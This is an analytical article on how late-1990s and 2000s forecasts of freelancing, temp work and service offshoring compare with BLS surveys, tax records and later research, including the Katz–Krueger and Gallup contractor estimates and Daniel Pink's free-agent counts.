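# How early-2000s forecasts of contingent and outsourced work held up

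## What was forecast, and how a labor forecast can be scored

Between the late 1990s and the late 2000s, American management writers, consultants, academics and government economists forecast how firms would get their work done. Some expected millions of employees to become freelancers or temps. Others expected service jobs such as programming and call handling to leave for India or the Philippines, and several gave a number and a year. The years they named (mostly 2005, 2010, 2012 and 2015) have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with labor statistics. The comparison is hard because some forecasters named no year and no US agency kept a full count of the jobs that moved abroad.

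### A bust, a slow recovery and an election

Firms had been outsourcing work for decades. Levine (2012), in *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*, a Congressional Research Service review, traced the overseas move of factory work to the 1970s and 1980s. After the recessions of the early 1980s, firms also began handing cleaning, accounting and other side activities to outside American companies, temp agencies and independent contractors. Service work later moved abroad, once fast, cheap phone and data lines let people there answer calls, write code or read scans for American clients. The Y2K problem encouraged this shift. American firms short of programmers in the late 1990s hired companies, mostly in India, to repair code that would have misread the year 2000, and reportedly liked the results. The savings looked large. Bernanke (2004), in *Trade and Jobs*,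 a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, cited an estimate of $6 an hour for software developers in India against $60 in the United States, though he added that Indian programmers generally did simpler work.

Then the dot-com boom collapsed. *International Trade* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows that employment in computer systems design grew 11.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2001 and then shrank 5.7 percent a year from March 2001 to June 2004. The recession ended in November 2001, but nonfarm employment kept falling, from 130.9 million in the last quarter of that year to 129.8 million in the third quarter of 2003. Between early 2001 and that low point, seven service industries that GAO associated with offshoring lost almost 10 percent of their jobs, while total nonfarm employment fell 2 percent.

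Some observers blamed offshoring for this "jobless recovery", but Bernanke blamed productivity, which rose 4.3 percent in 2002 and 5.4 percent in 2003 and let firms meet demand without hiring. Levine (2005), in *Offshoring (a.k.a. Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Insecurity Among U.S. Workers*, found estimates that attributed 3 to 10 percent of the net job loss to offshoring.

2004 was also a presidential election year. In February N. Gregory Mankiw, who chaired President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, described offshoring as a new way of doing international trade, and politicians of both parties attacked him for saying so. Five House Democrats asked GAO how much offshoring there was. In May the technology research firm Forrester (2004) described its own forecast, that 3.3 million service jobs would move offshore by 2015, as "widely quoted" in the national debate about jobs.

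### The terms, and one call-center worker

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs, defines the official terms for nonstandard work in its *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note*. A contingent worker holds a job that is temporary or that the worker does not expect to last, for reasons related to the job itself. Someone hired for six months to replace a teacher on leave is contingent, but a student who plans to quit a fast-food job after graduating is not, because the restaurant will fill the job again.

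An alternative work arrangement is defined separately, by who pays the worker and on what terms. BLS recognizes four kinds: independent contractors (including consultants and freelancers), on-call workers, temporary help agency workers, and workers provided by contract firms. A person can be contingent, in an alternative arrangement, or both. BLS counted the two groups seven times between 1995 and 2023 through the Contingent Worker Supplement, a set of extra questions in its monthly household survey.

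Self-employment only partly overlaps with independent contracting. A restaurant owner, for example, is self-employed but not an independent contractor. Most BLS counts of the self-employed leave out people who have incorporated their business, although the 2023 supplement includes them.

In domestic outsourcing, a firm hires another firm in the same country to do work that its own employees used to do. Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to a supplier or to the firm's own subsidiary. In 2004, GAO found no commonly accepted definition of offshoring. Levine's 2005 report lists some of the open questions, including whether the term covers buying from an American vendor with staff overseas.

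A woman with a steady job answering billing calls as a direct employee of a bank is neither contingent nor in an alternative arrangement. BLS's payroll survey, which collects job counts from employers, counts her job in banking.

Suppose the bank lets her go and then takes her back through a temp agency. The agency employs and pays her, as BLS's industry guide *Employment Services* explains, so the payroll survey counts one fewer job in banking and one more in temporary help, even though she works at the same desk. The supplement counts her as a temporary help agency worker, and also as contingent if her assignment is for a limited time.

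Next the bank hires a call-handling company across town, and the company hires her. Her payroll job shifts again, to business support services. The supplement counts her as a contract-firm worker only if she usually serves one customer and usually works at that customer's site. If she sits in the company's own building, or answers for three banks, BLS treats her as an ordinary employee in no alternative arrangement at all. Much domestic outsourcing therefore never enters the supplement's count. (If she took the calls at home as a freelancer, she would drop out of the payroll survey and enter the supplement as an independent contractor.)

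Finally, the bank gives the calls to a supplier in Manila. The person who now answers them appears in no American employment statistic. The bank's payment shows up among service imports, and the payroll survey shows one job fewer but not why. The government's Mass Layoff Survey might have recorded the cause, but only if the site had more than 50 employees, at least 50 of them claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks, and the bank gave overseas relocation as its reason. If the bank owned the Manila center, statistics on foreign investment would cover its staff. If the bank kept everyone in Ohio and put only its next hundred jobs in Manila, American employment data would show no change.

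### The forecasts

The free-agent forecasts came largely from management writers. Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher of MIT published "The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy" in 1998, and Daniel Pink, a former speechwriter for Vice President Gore, published *Free Agent Nation* in 2001. In *The Future at Work*, a RAND study for the Labor Department, Karoly and Panis (2004) expected a similar shift but described it less dramatically.

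Hecker (2001), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reported the bureau's official projections for 2000 to 2010. According to the consultancy Avasant, BLS expected personnel supply, the industry made up of employment and temp agencies, to add 1.9 million jobs over that decade, more than any other industry. A later BLS table extends the projections to 2012.

KDnuggets' *Forrester predicts 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore* (2002) relayed the first Forrester forecast, which also predicted that $136 billion in wages would move offshore. Forrester revised the forecast in 2004. GAO summarized work by Gartner, Deloitte and Goldman Sachs, as well as a study by Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll at Berkeley. Levine's 2012 review covers later work by Robert Atkinson and Howard Wial at the Brookings Institution and by the economist Alan Blinder. Bernanke expected less offshoring, as did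 the president of the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), a trade group, whom Levine quoted in 2005.

| Author | Date | Claim | Horizon | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malone and Laubacher | 1998 | Networks of freelancers take over much of the work of large firms | No fixed year | Direction only |
| Pink | 2001 | Free agents, already 33 million by his count, become more common | No fixed year | The count, yes; the growth, direction only |
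| Hecker (BLS) | Nov. 2001 | Total jobs rise 22.2 million to 167.8 million; self-employed rise from 11.5 to 11.7 million | 2010 | Yes |
| BLS | 2001 | Personnel supply adds 1.9 million jobs | 2010 | Yes |
| BLS | Feb. 2004 | Total jobs reach 165.3 million; nonfarm self-employed and unpaid family workers rise from 9.02 to 9.16 million | 2012 | Yes |
| Forrester | Nov. 2002 | 3.3 million service jobs move abroad, 588,000 of them by the end of 2005 | 2015 | Indirectly |
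| Forrester | May 2004 | 3.4 million move, 830,000 of them by the end of 2005 | 2015 | Indirectly |
| Gartner | July 2003 | 500,000 IT jobs may be displaced | End of 2004 | Indirectly |
| Deloitte | 2003 | 850,000 financial jobs, 15 percent of the industry, may move | None in GAO's summary | Indirectly, given a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Sept. 2003 | A few hundred thousand jobs a year could move; up to 6 million affected | 2–3 years; a decade | Indirectly |
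| Bardhan and Kroll | Fall 2003 | 14 million jobs, 11 percent of the workforce, are in at-risk occupations | None | No, as a forecast |
| ITAA's president | March 2004 | Under 2 percent of IT jobs have left; close to 10 percent at most will | Early 2010s | Indirectly |
| Bernanke | March 2004 | Offshoring proceeds more slowly than the dire predictions and does not hold back the job recovery | "Some considerable time" | In part |
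| Karoly and Panis | 2004 | Self-employment and other nonstandard work grow; firms outsource noncore functions | 10–15 years | Direction only |
| Atkinson and Wial | Feb. 2007 | 2.2 percent of jobs in 246 metropolitan areas move abroad | 2015 | Indirectly |
| Blinder | 2009 | 22.2 to 29.0 percent of 2004 jobs are offshorable | None | No, as a forecast |

"Indirectly" marks a claim that gives a quantity for which there is no official count. Levine wrote in 2012 that no comprehensive data existed on jobs lost to offshoring.

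### Rules for scoring

A forecast must name a year and a quantity before anyone can show it wrong. Karoly and Panis gave a span of 10 to 15 years but did not say how large the shift toward nonstandard work would be, so even a small increase would match their forecast. Quantities also need careful reading. Forrester's yearly figures are running totals, with 315,000 jobs gone by the end of 2003, 540,000 by 2004, and 1.2 million by 2008. At one point, Levine's 2005 report added the yearly totals together and arrived at "almost five million" jobs through 2008, about four times what Forrester had forecast.

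The measure used to score a forecast should be chosen before anyone looks at the outcome, because the choice can determine the score. Hecker put the self-employed at 11.5 million in 2000. The table for the next round of projections has 9.0 million for 2002, but that figure excludes farming and lists secondary jobs separately. Most of the gap comes from whom each table counts, so comparing the old forecast with the new table could falsely suggest that self-employment collapsed. Estimates of offshoring differ even more. Employers in the Mass Layoff Survey attributed 13,000 layoffs in 2003 to overseas relocation, about 96 percent of them in manufacturing, while Forrester estimated that 315,000 service jobs had already moved overseas by the end of that year. The survey missed small sites and small layoffs, and Forrester relied on interviews, company surveys and its own judgment, so neither number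 can simply be treated as the true figure when judging the other.

Gross displacement is the number of jobs that one cause moves or eliminates. Net employment change is job gains minus job losses from all causes. By Bernanke's figures, American employers eliminated about 7.7 million jobs a quarter, or 31 million a year, and about 15 million a year excluding seasonal and other short layoffs. They created about 17 million, so private employment grew by some 1.8 million a year. Two hundred thousand offshored jobs a year is a little over 1 percent of the 15 million, and Bernanke concluded that offshoring could not explain much of the weak labor market. The same 200,000 is 11 percent of the net gain, so people on opposite sides of the 2004 argument could each cite a correct percentage. Forrester's 3.3 million is a gross figure, about 220,000 a year from 2000 to 2015, and Forrester made no estimate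 of jobs created elsewhere. A rise in total employment by 2015 would therefore not refute it.

Measuring offshoring's effect on employment also requires estimating what employment would have been without it. An occupation can shrink for reasons unrelated to offshoring, as computer jobs surely did in part after the dot-com bust, and an occupation that grows might have grown faster. In 2004 Global Insight, a forecasting firm, ran a model of the economy with and without offshoring. GAO reports the firm's estimate that offshoring accounted for 104,000 of the 372,000 IT jobs lost between 2000 and 2003. This is the right kind of comparison, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the model. The firm's forecast assumed a 40 percent saving from moving software work abroad, and ITAA, the trade group, paid for the study.

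A forecast can also be close to the outcome without showing any skill, so the usual test is to compare it with a naive benchmark that just continues the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics judges its industry projections against a straight line fitted to the previous ten years, and its occupational projections against the assumption that every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. Hecker's projected gain of 22.2 million jobs was only about a million more than the gain of the previous decade. Repeating the previous decade's gain would have given about 166.8 million jobs for 2010, against his 167.8 million. His projection for the self-employed, up 1.7 percent in ten years, is close to no change. Consultants' forecasts of offshoring have no such benchmark, because there was no past series of offshored jobs to extend.

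The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calls its numbers projections rather than forecasts. It describes a projection as a plausible scenario that assumes social and demographic trends continue and no major war or natural disaster occurs, and that leaves out the business cycle. The bureau adds that its methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change." Readers still use the numbers as predictions. *BLS Releases 2000-2010 Employment Projections* (2001) mentions career guidance and the planning of training programs among their uses. It is therefore fair to score a projection against what happened, provided the scorer separates a failed assumption from a failed judgment about an occupation or industry. For example, in its next round BLS projected 2.4 million fewer jobs for 2012 than it had previously projected for 2010, partly because of the 2001 recession.

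Offshorability scores are even less like predictions. Bardhan and Kroll called their 14 million the "outer limit" of direct job loss, and Blinder rated whether a job could be done from abroad, not whether an employer would send it there. Researchers can still test such a ranking by checking whether high-scoring occupations grew more slowly than low-scoring ones, but they can't use that test to judge whether 14 million was too high or too low.

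## How workers are counted: household surveys, payrolls and tax returns

Estimates of how many Americans work mainly as independent contractors range from about 7 percent to about 15 percent of the workforce. Between 2000 and 2014, self-employment fell in the government's household survey but rose on tax returns. A forecast about free agents can look right or wrong depending on the source used. Each source has gaps that depend on who supplies the answers.

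### The two monthly surveys

The monthly jobs report combines a survey of households with a survey of employers. In the May 2025 report, BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2025), the 4.2 percent unemployment rate came from the household survey and the gain of 139,000 jobs came from the survey of employers' payrolls.

For the household survey, Census Bureau staff contact about 60,000 households on behalf of BLS. They ask whether each person worked during a particular week and, if so, whether the main job was with a government, a company or a nonprofit, or was self-employment. One member of the household may answer for the others, so a freelancer's wife might say that he works for the company that sends him most of his projects, and BLS would then record him as an employee.

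Interviewers also ask about second jobs, and people often leave them out. *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger, 2019) describes an experiment with 2,291 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. When asked a question modeled on the survey's, 39 percent reported more than one job or business in the previous week. The researchers then asked whether anyone had left out a gig or small paid job, and 61 percent of those who had reported only one job said yes. Including these people raises the share with more than one job to 77 percent. All the participants did online gigs, so the percentages don't apply to the country as a whole. The experiment also doesn't show whether people have become more likely to leave out jobs over time.

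In the household survey, the unincorporated self-employed fell from 7.5 percent of workers in 2000 to 6.3 percent in 2016. Most of the decline came from owners of businesses with employees, so it does not show that freelancing shrank.

Employers report only the people on their own payrolls, so someone with two employers is counted twice. A bank call handler who went freelance would drop out of the payroll count, but the household survey would still count her as employed. Payroll data therefore cannot measure freelancing, though they do provide a monthly count of temp agency employees.

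Response rates have fallen for both the household and employer surveys. GAO reports that studies by agency staff found the decline had limited effects on the household survey's accuracy, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has not released its assessments of the employer survey. BLS has no household survey data for October 2025 because of the government shutdown.

### The Contingent Worker Supplement

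To find contingent workers, the supplement's interviewers ask employees whether their job is temporary, and whether they could keep it as long as they wished if the economy and their own performance held up. If an employee says the job is temporary or that they could not stay, the interviewers ask why.

Interviewers do not ask independent contractors or the self-employed these questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) classifies them as contingent only if they have worked that way for a year or less and expect to continue for at most another year. A consultant who has worked for herself for five years does not count as contingent, however uncertain her next contract is. BLS's *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024) reports that 4.1 percent of independent contractors were contingent in 2023, compared with 54.8 percent of temp agency workers. The contingent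 rate therefore cannot show whether a forecast about free agents was right.

A separate set of questions covers alternative arrangements. Interviewers ask people who have already described themselves as self-employed whether they are independent contractors, consultants or freelancers, or something else, such as shop owners. They ask employees about independent contracting only if those employees have not already been identified as on-call, temp agency or contract-firm workers.

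BLS's *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024) gives the results of all seven rounds as percentages of everyone employed. The last row adds up the four arrangements, so it counts a small number of people twice.

| | Feb. 1995 | Feb. 1997 | Feb. 1999 | Feb. 2001 | Feb. 2005 | May 2017 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent workers | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
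| Independent contractors | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| On-call workers | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Temporary help agency workers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Workers provided by contract firms | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Four arrangements, summed | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

Over 28 years the contractor share varied by about one percentage point, and it was the same in 2023 as in 2005. The contingent share fell overall. A narrower definition of contingent work, with a one-year limit, gives much smaller numbers. Under that definition, a Department of Labor statement on the 2017 round put the contingent share at 1.3 percent of wage and salary workers, or 1.6 percent with the self-employed and independent contractors included, both record lows.

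The 2023 figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because BLS collected them in July, when seasonal jobs may differ from those of February or May, and had changed some questions. Through 2017, interviewers told people recorded as employees that a contractor is someone who finds customers on their own. The 2023 question drops that phrase, which could have led more people to say they were contractors. But the effect looks small. Contractors whom the basic survey had recorded as employees made up 15.4 percent of all contractors in 2023, against 12 to 14 percent in earlier rounds. That difference accounts for 0.2 or 0.3 of a percentage point of the 0.5-point rise in contractors' share of employment since 2017.

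The percentages in the table cover main jobs only. In 2023 BLS asked about second jobs for the first time and found 1.9 million people working as independent contractors on the side, in addition to the 11.9 million who did so as their main job.

Work found through apps has been harder to measure. In 2017 about 3 percent of workers said they had done some in the previous week. BLS then checked the answers against job descriptions and employers' names and reclassified 69 percent of the yes answers as mistakes, including 95 percent of those from people in public administration. That left 1 percent of the workforce. BLS rewrote the questions for 2023, and its *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* proposes asking about the previous four weeks to catch short or occasional work. BLS also ran the supplement in May 2025, but in June 2026 its table of alternative arrangements still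 showed the July 2023 figures.

### The 2015 survey and its correction

The supplement went unfunded for twelve years after 2005, during which Uber and similar platforms appeared. Lawrence Katz of Harvard and Alan Krueger of Princeton, both former chief economists of the Labor Department, ran their own version in October and November 2015. They put questions closely modeled on the supplement's to RAND's American Life Panel, a group of people who regularly answer online surveys.

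Of the 2,194 workers in Katz and Krueger's sample, 20.5 percent were in an alternative arrangement. The panel had too many self-employed people, so Katz and Krueger gave them less weight to match the household survey, which lowered the share to 15.8 percent. The supplement had found 10.7 percent in 2005. The share had barely changed in the decade before 2005 but seemed to have risen by about five percentage points in the decade after. Tax filings also showed more self-employment, which seemed to support this finding.

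BLS then secured money for a new round and published the results in June 2018. Its figure for May 2017 was 10.1 percent, slightly below that of 2005, which the labor-law blog OnLabor called surprising. In a 2019 article, Katz and Krueger tried to explain the gap between the BLS figure and that of their own 2015 survey. When they used the same age range and definition of a contract worker for both surveys, the 2017 figure was 10.5 percent, 5.3 points lower than the 15.8 percent for 2015.

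The panel included too many people with several jobs, who are more likely to be freelancers. Even after weighting, 13.1 percent of its workers held more than one job, compared with 5.2 percent in the household survey of the same month. When Katz and Krueger also reduced the weight given to these workers, the estimate fell by 2.1 points, from 15.8 to 13.7 percent.

Another 1.5 points may come from differences in who answered the questions. Everyone in the RAND panel answered for themselves, but about half of the supplement's answers come from another member of the household. In 2017 the supplement found 11.8 percent in alternative arrangements among people who answered for themselves and 8.9 percent among people for whom someone else answered. If the gap arises only because other household members know less about the person's work, having everyone answer personally would raise the total by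 half of that 2.9-point gap. Katz and Krueger were not certain of this explanation, because people who freelance from home may also be more likely to answer the phone.

The business cycle explained 0.6 of a percentage point. Unemployment fell from 5.0 percent in late 2015 to 4.3 percent in May 2017, and across the supplement's first six rounds, each additional point of unemployment was associated with a share of alternative work about 0.9 of a point higher. After this adjustment, roughly one point of the 5.3-point gap remains unexplained.

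The mistake was to compare two different surveys and read the difference as change over time. Relatives answered for about half the supplement's sample in both 2005 and 2017, which may have caused an undercount in both years. Katz and Krueger's 2015 survey avoided this possible undercount by using a panel whose members answered for themselves, and the jump in the measured share looked like growth. After their corrections, the rise from 2005 to 2015 was one to two percentage points.

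They still concluded that alternative work had probably grown a little, by about 0.06 of a percentage point a year after adjusting for unemployment, or one point between 2000 and 2017. A trend that small, fitted to six surveys, is weak evidence, but a simpler comparison supports it. Unemployment averaged the same in the 1999 and 2001 rounds as in May 2017, and the share of workers in alternative work rose from 9.5 to 10.5 percent.

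### Tax returns

Tax records cover a whole year instead of one week. Employers send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a W-2 form for each employee. A firm that pays a self-employed contractor $600 or more in a year reports the payments on a 1099 form. The contractor declares revenue and expenses on Schedule C of the personal return, and pays Social Security and Medicare taxes through Schedule SE once profits pass $433. A family that hires a piano teacher files no 1099, so the IRS learns of that income only if the teacher declares it.

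If a school aide earns $4,000 a year driving for a ride-hailing app on weekends, the payroll survey counts her school job. The household survey records her as an employee, perhaps with a second job, and before 2023 the supplement would have classified her as having a traditional arrangement. Through 2016 the platform would probably have sent the IRS a form about her. From 2017, some large platforms filed only for drivers who grossed at least $20,000, and Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* that nearly a million platform workers a year dropped out of the firm-reported data. Her profit after gas and other car costs may be so small that she doesn't file a Schedule C or SE either.

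Schedule C filings rose from 12.9 percent of employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016, while the household survey showed self-employment falling. One possible explanation was that tax records captured gig work that surveys missed. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) tested this in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, using the full set of federal returns. They found that the share of workers declaring self-employment income rose by about two percentage points from 2000 to 2014. Payments that firms reported on 1099s grew in the early 2000s but were roughly flat from 2007 to 2014. Platform work grew rapidly after 2014, just as declared self-employment stopped growing.

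The growth in declared self-employment came mostly from low-wage parents, who have a tax incentive to declare it. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low earners a refund that grows with their earnings up to a ceiling, and the Child Tax Credit adds to it. A parent with one child and wages below the ceiling can gain up to 31 cents for each additional dollar of declared earnings, after paying Social Security and Medicare taxes on it. Declaring $3,000 from cutting hair could bring such a parent up to $930, while a worker without children would lose money by declaring the same income.

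Parents might also work more after having a child, so a rise in declared income does not by itself show that only the reporting changed. To separate the two, Garin and his coauthors used the rule that a child must be born by December 31 to count for that year's credits. They compared parents whose first child was born in the fifteen days before the new year with those whose first child was born in the fifteen days after, leaving out the dates closest to the holiday in case someone had shifted a birth. Few parents with a late-December due date can know months ahead which side of the new year the birth will fall on, so both groups had worked that year under the same expectations. When they filed their returns, only the December parents had a child to claim.

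From 2011 on, December parents were 1.3 percentage points more likely to declare self-employment income, on a base of 7.2 percent. Among parents whose wages were low enough for extra income to raise the credit, the gap was 4.6 points on a base of 10.8 percent. Among those with higher wages, there was no gap. Wages reported by employers and contract payments reported by firms did not differ between the groups, so the gap came from how parents filed their taxes rather than how they worked.

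The effect also grew among low-wage parents, from about 1 point in 2000 to about 6 in 2015. The credits became only slightly more generous over that time, and most of the growth came before the main expansion in 2009. Garin and colleagues attribute the growth to knowledge of the rules spreading from place to place, because the effect was largest in areas where many filers already declared exactly the income that brings the biggest refund. Some of the declared income was invented. IRS audits found almost no false self-employment income in 2001 but a rising share later, and only among people who could gain from it. False claims explain only about a fifth of the increase, though, and much of the rest may be real side income that people had never reported before.

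How much of the national rise this explains depends on the calculation. Applying the birth estimates directly removes about half a percentage point from the 2014 share, a quarter of the growth since 2000. This is probably too low, because it measures only parents' response in the first weeks after they learn they are eligible. A second calculation gives low-wage parents the self-employment rate of childless workers of the same age, sex and wage, which removes about half the growth. It assumes that the two groups' actual work would have changed in the same way. When the researchers made the same substitution in the firm-reported data, hardly anything changed, which supports the assumption. The 2022 paper's summary put the contribution of reporting at "as much as 59 percent". The published version, Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025), limits the argument to the years after 2005, when self-employment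 on tax returns rose without a matching change in firms' payments to contractors.

### Asking more carefully

Garin and his coauthors showed that part of the rise in one series was an artifact. In *The Independent Contractor Workforce*, Abraham, Hershbein and colleagues (2023) argue that the household surveys have undercounted contractors all along.

The research started with focus groups of 22 people who did contract work, many of whom said they "worked for" their clients. One freelance journalist told people he worked for the local newspaper because explaining the arrangement took too long. Uber drivers did not think of passengers as customers they had found themselves. A dog walker with five clients believed she was an employee of each, although none of them took taxes out of her pay.

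The researchers then added questions to a national Gallup telephone survey of about 61,000 adults in 2018 and 2019. Interviewers asked a random group of those who said they had an employer whether they were an employee on that job or an independent contractor, consultant or freelancer. They asked the rest whether the employer took taxes out of their pay. Both versions gave similar results. Of the people who had said they worked for an employer, 9.9 percent turned out to be contractors on at least one job, and 8.0 percent on their main job.

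With these people included, independent contractors made up 14.8 percent of workers by main job, more than twice the 6.9 percent in the 2017 supplement. Most of the difference came from people whom an ordinary survey would record as employees. They made up 6.7 percent of workers in the Gallup data and 1.0 percent in the supplement. They were more often young, Black or Hispanic, and less educated, and many worked few hours. The gap is smaller among people who worked at least 15 hours a week, at 12.9 percent in the Gallup data and 6.5 percent in the supplement.

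The Gallup survey has its own weakness. Only 8 to 10 percent of the people it tried to reach took part, and weighting by age, sex, race and education cannot correct for every way in which they might differ from the rest. The 2015 panel also matched the population on such traits, and still had far too many people with several jobs. Tax records are consistent with the Gallup survey's results, though. When researchers matched household survey answers with tax returns for 2015, they found about 5 million people who reported only wages to the interviewer and only self-employment income to the IRS, and only 1.4 million who did the reverse. Some of those mismatches may be reporting effects of the kind Garin and his coauthors found, but Abraham and colleagues read that work as evidence that the early tax figures were too low, not that the 2015 figure was too high.

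### Level and trend

The 2018 share of 14.8 percent is not evidence of growth since 2001, because nobody measured the 2001 share in the same way. Comparing it with the supplement's 6.4 percent for 2001 would repeat the mistake of 2015.

If the Gallup figure is right, the 2017 supplement counted about 47 percent of all contractors. If it counted the same fraction in 2001, the true contractor share that year was about 13.7 percent, and it grew by only about one point by 2017. For the share to have risen from 10 to 14.8 percent instead, the supplement would have had to count 64 percent of contractors in 2001 and 47 percent in 2017. That is possible, and Katz and Krueger thought that reporting errors probably get worse when work arrangements are changing. The supplement also contains a hint of this. The gap between people who answered for themselves and people whose relatives answered for them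 widened from 1.7 points in 1995 to 2.9 in 2017, and the whole decline in alternative work between 2005 and 2017 occurred among people whose relatives answered. But even among people who answered for themselves, the share in alternative arrangements rose only from 10.4 percent in 2001 to 11.8 in 2005, and was still 11.8 in 2017.

The period a question covers can also change the estimate a great deal. In three surveys from 2015 and 2016 that Abraham and her coauthors cite, 18.5 percent of adults were doing informal paid work at the time, 28 percent had done some in the past month and 36 percent had done some in the past six months. The surveys probably counted much the same kinds of work over longer and longer periods, but a reader who saw the three figures side by side could mistake them for rapid growth. Garin (2024), in *Is gig work transforming the labor market?*, traces almost all the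 very high estimates of gig work to what the surveys ask, and notes that the contractor share in the supplement was 7 percent in both 1995 and 2017.

The best independent check on the trend is the 1099 record, because firms file the forms whether or not workers think of themselves as self-employed. In the 2026 update by Garin and colleagues, contract work outside the platforms stayed very stable as a share of the workforce from 2000 to 2019. Including platform work, the share of workers with any 1099 contract income grew by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2018, mostly after 2013. The number of platform workers then rose from 1.9 million in 2019 to more than 5.5 million in 2023, as the pandemic moved many people into delivery work, while other contract work shrank by about 11 percent from its 2018 level. All 1099 work made up 11.2 percent of the workforce in 2018, after correction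 for missing platform forms, and 11.3 percent in 2023.

Counts based on 1099 forms include anyone who received even one reportable payment during the year. Before the pandemic, about 85 percent of platform workers used the income to supplement a wage job. The counts miss contractors who work only for households, such as a dog walker with five clients. If the number of these contractors has grown since 2000, neither the 1099 forms nor the Contingent Worker Supplement would reliably show it.

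## Forecasts of a workforce of free agents

The forecast that Americans would leave their employers to work for themselves rested on a large count of people who supposedly already did so and a theory of why firms would need fewer employees. Daniel Pink gave the best-known count, and Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher gave the best-known theory.

### Pink's head count

In the business magazine *Fast Company*, Pink (1997) added together 14 million self-employed people, 8.3 million independent contractors and 2.3 million people who found work through temp agencies. He rounded the total of 24.6 million to 25 million and offered it as a guess.

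Pink's total counts most of the contractors twice. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 88 percent of independent contractors in 1997 were self-employed, so about 7.3 million of Pink's 8.3 million contractors were probably already among his 14 million self-employed. Counting them only once lowers the total to about 17 million. His figure for temps is also roughly twice the 1.2 million estimated from the 1999 household supplement.

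Pink supported his estimate with the 74 million copies of Form 1099-MISC that the IRS expected to mail the following January, calling the form the pay stub of free agents. But one free agent could receive several forms. Deborah Risi, a marketing consultant he profiled in the same article, worked for four to six clients at a time and could have received a form from each. Firms also used the 1099-MISC to report rents and royalties.

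The count of free agents had grown to 33 million by 2001, when Pink's book *Free Agent Nation* appeared. Pink told the online magazine Salon (2001) that there were about 30 million, or roughly one worker in four, including about 3 million temps. The publisher's description, Hachette Book Group's *Free Agent Nation*, sorts free agents into soloists, temps and microbusinesses. Subtracting the temps leaves about 27 million soloists and owners of very small firms, nearly twice the 14 million self-employed in Pink's 1997 article.

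The February 2001 household supplement gives a much lower number. *Share of Workers in 'Nonstandard' Jobs Declines*, Wenger's briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that 6.1 percent of workers in that survey were independent contractors, 4.1 percent were other self-employed people and 0.9 percent were temps. Together these groups made up 11.1 percent of workers, or about 15 million people, half the number Pink gave Salon.

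The supplement misses many contractors, however. If contractors were about 13.7 percent of workers in 2001, as the Gallup survey suggests, the three groups together came to about 19 percent. Pink's "one in four" was then too high by about a third, rather than more than double the actual share, as the official table suggests. This comparison doesn't show whether free agency was growing, though. Pink's totals rose by a third, from 25 million in 1997 to 33 million in 2001, but he built them from different categories.

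Those categories had loose boundaries. Pink told Brian Lamb of C-SPAN that he had no "pure, scientific definition" of a free agent, but that the person should be working for themselves and "largely untethered from a large organization". Temps fit this description badly because an agency employs them, and Salon's list of free agents included the "perma-temp" who spends years at one company without benefits. Pink also told Sohodojo, a website for small businesses, that a two-person company was probably both a small business and a pair of free agents, so adding a count of businesses to a count of people risks counting the same people twice.

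Pink could not tell from his interviews how many people would become free agents. He spent more than a year traveling through about half the states, talked face to face with over 300 people whom he found through contacts and contacts of contacts, and collected more than 1,100 questionnaires through his website. Nearly all of these people were free agents at the time. When explaining why they had left their jobs, few mentioned money, and many complained of bad bosses, office politics and not being themselves at work. His sample mostly left out people who had tried working alone and gone back to a job, and the far larger number who disliked their bosses but stayed.

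Other counts from the same years are no easier to reconcile. Insurance Journal's *Another Major Shift* (2001) reported a rise from 4 million independent workers in 1990 to 23.6 million in 2000, using data from Joanne H. Pratt Associates, a firm that studied telecommuting. A sixfold rise should have been at least partly visible in the household supplement, but the contractor share there went from 6.7 percent in 1995 to 6.4 percent in 2001. Malone and Laubacher (2000), in *Rebirth of the guild*, wrote that more than a quarter of American workers had no traditional full-time job. That fraction matches Wenger's figures, but nearly half of those workers were regular part-timers, such as a cashier who works 25 hours a week for one supermarket. Pink's quarter left out regular part-timers, so the two fractions agreed only by coincidence.

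This way of counting remained in use after the boom. In 2014 the Freelancers Union and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, reported that 53 million Americans, or 34 percent of the workforce, were freelancers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Despite Freelancers Union/Upwork claim, freelancing is not becoming Americans' main source of income* compares this with official figures for the same year, which show 14.8 million self-employed people, or 10.1 percent of employment. Most of the difference comes from the definition, because the 53 million included anyone who had done supplemental, temporary or project work in the previous twelve months.

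| Count | Year | Who is in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink, *Fast Company* | 1997 | Self-employed, contractors and temps, with most contractors counted twice | 25 million |
| Household supplement, as the Society for Human Resource Management reported it | 1999 | Contractors, on-call, temp agency and contract-firm workers, main job only | 12.2 million |
| Insurance Journal | 2000 | Independent workers, as a telecommuting research firm defined them | 23.6 million |
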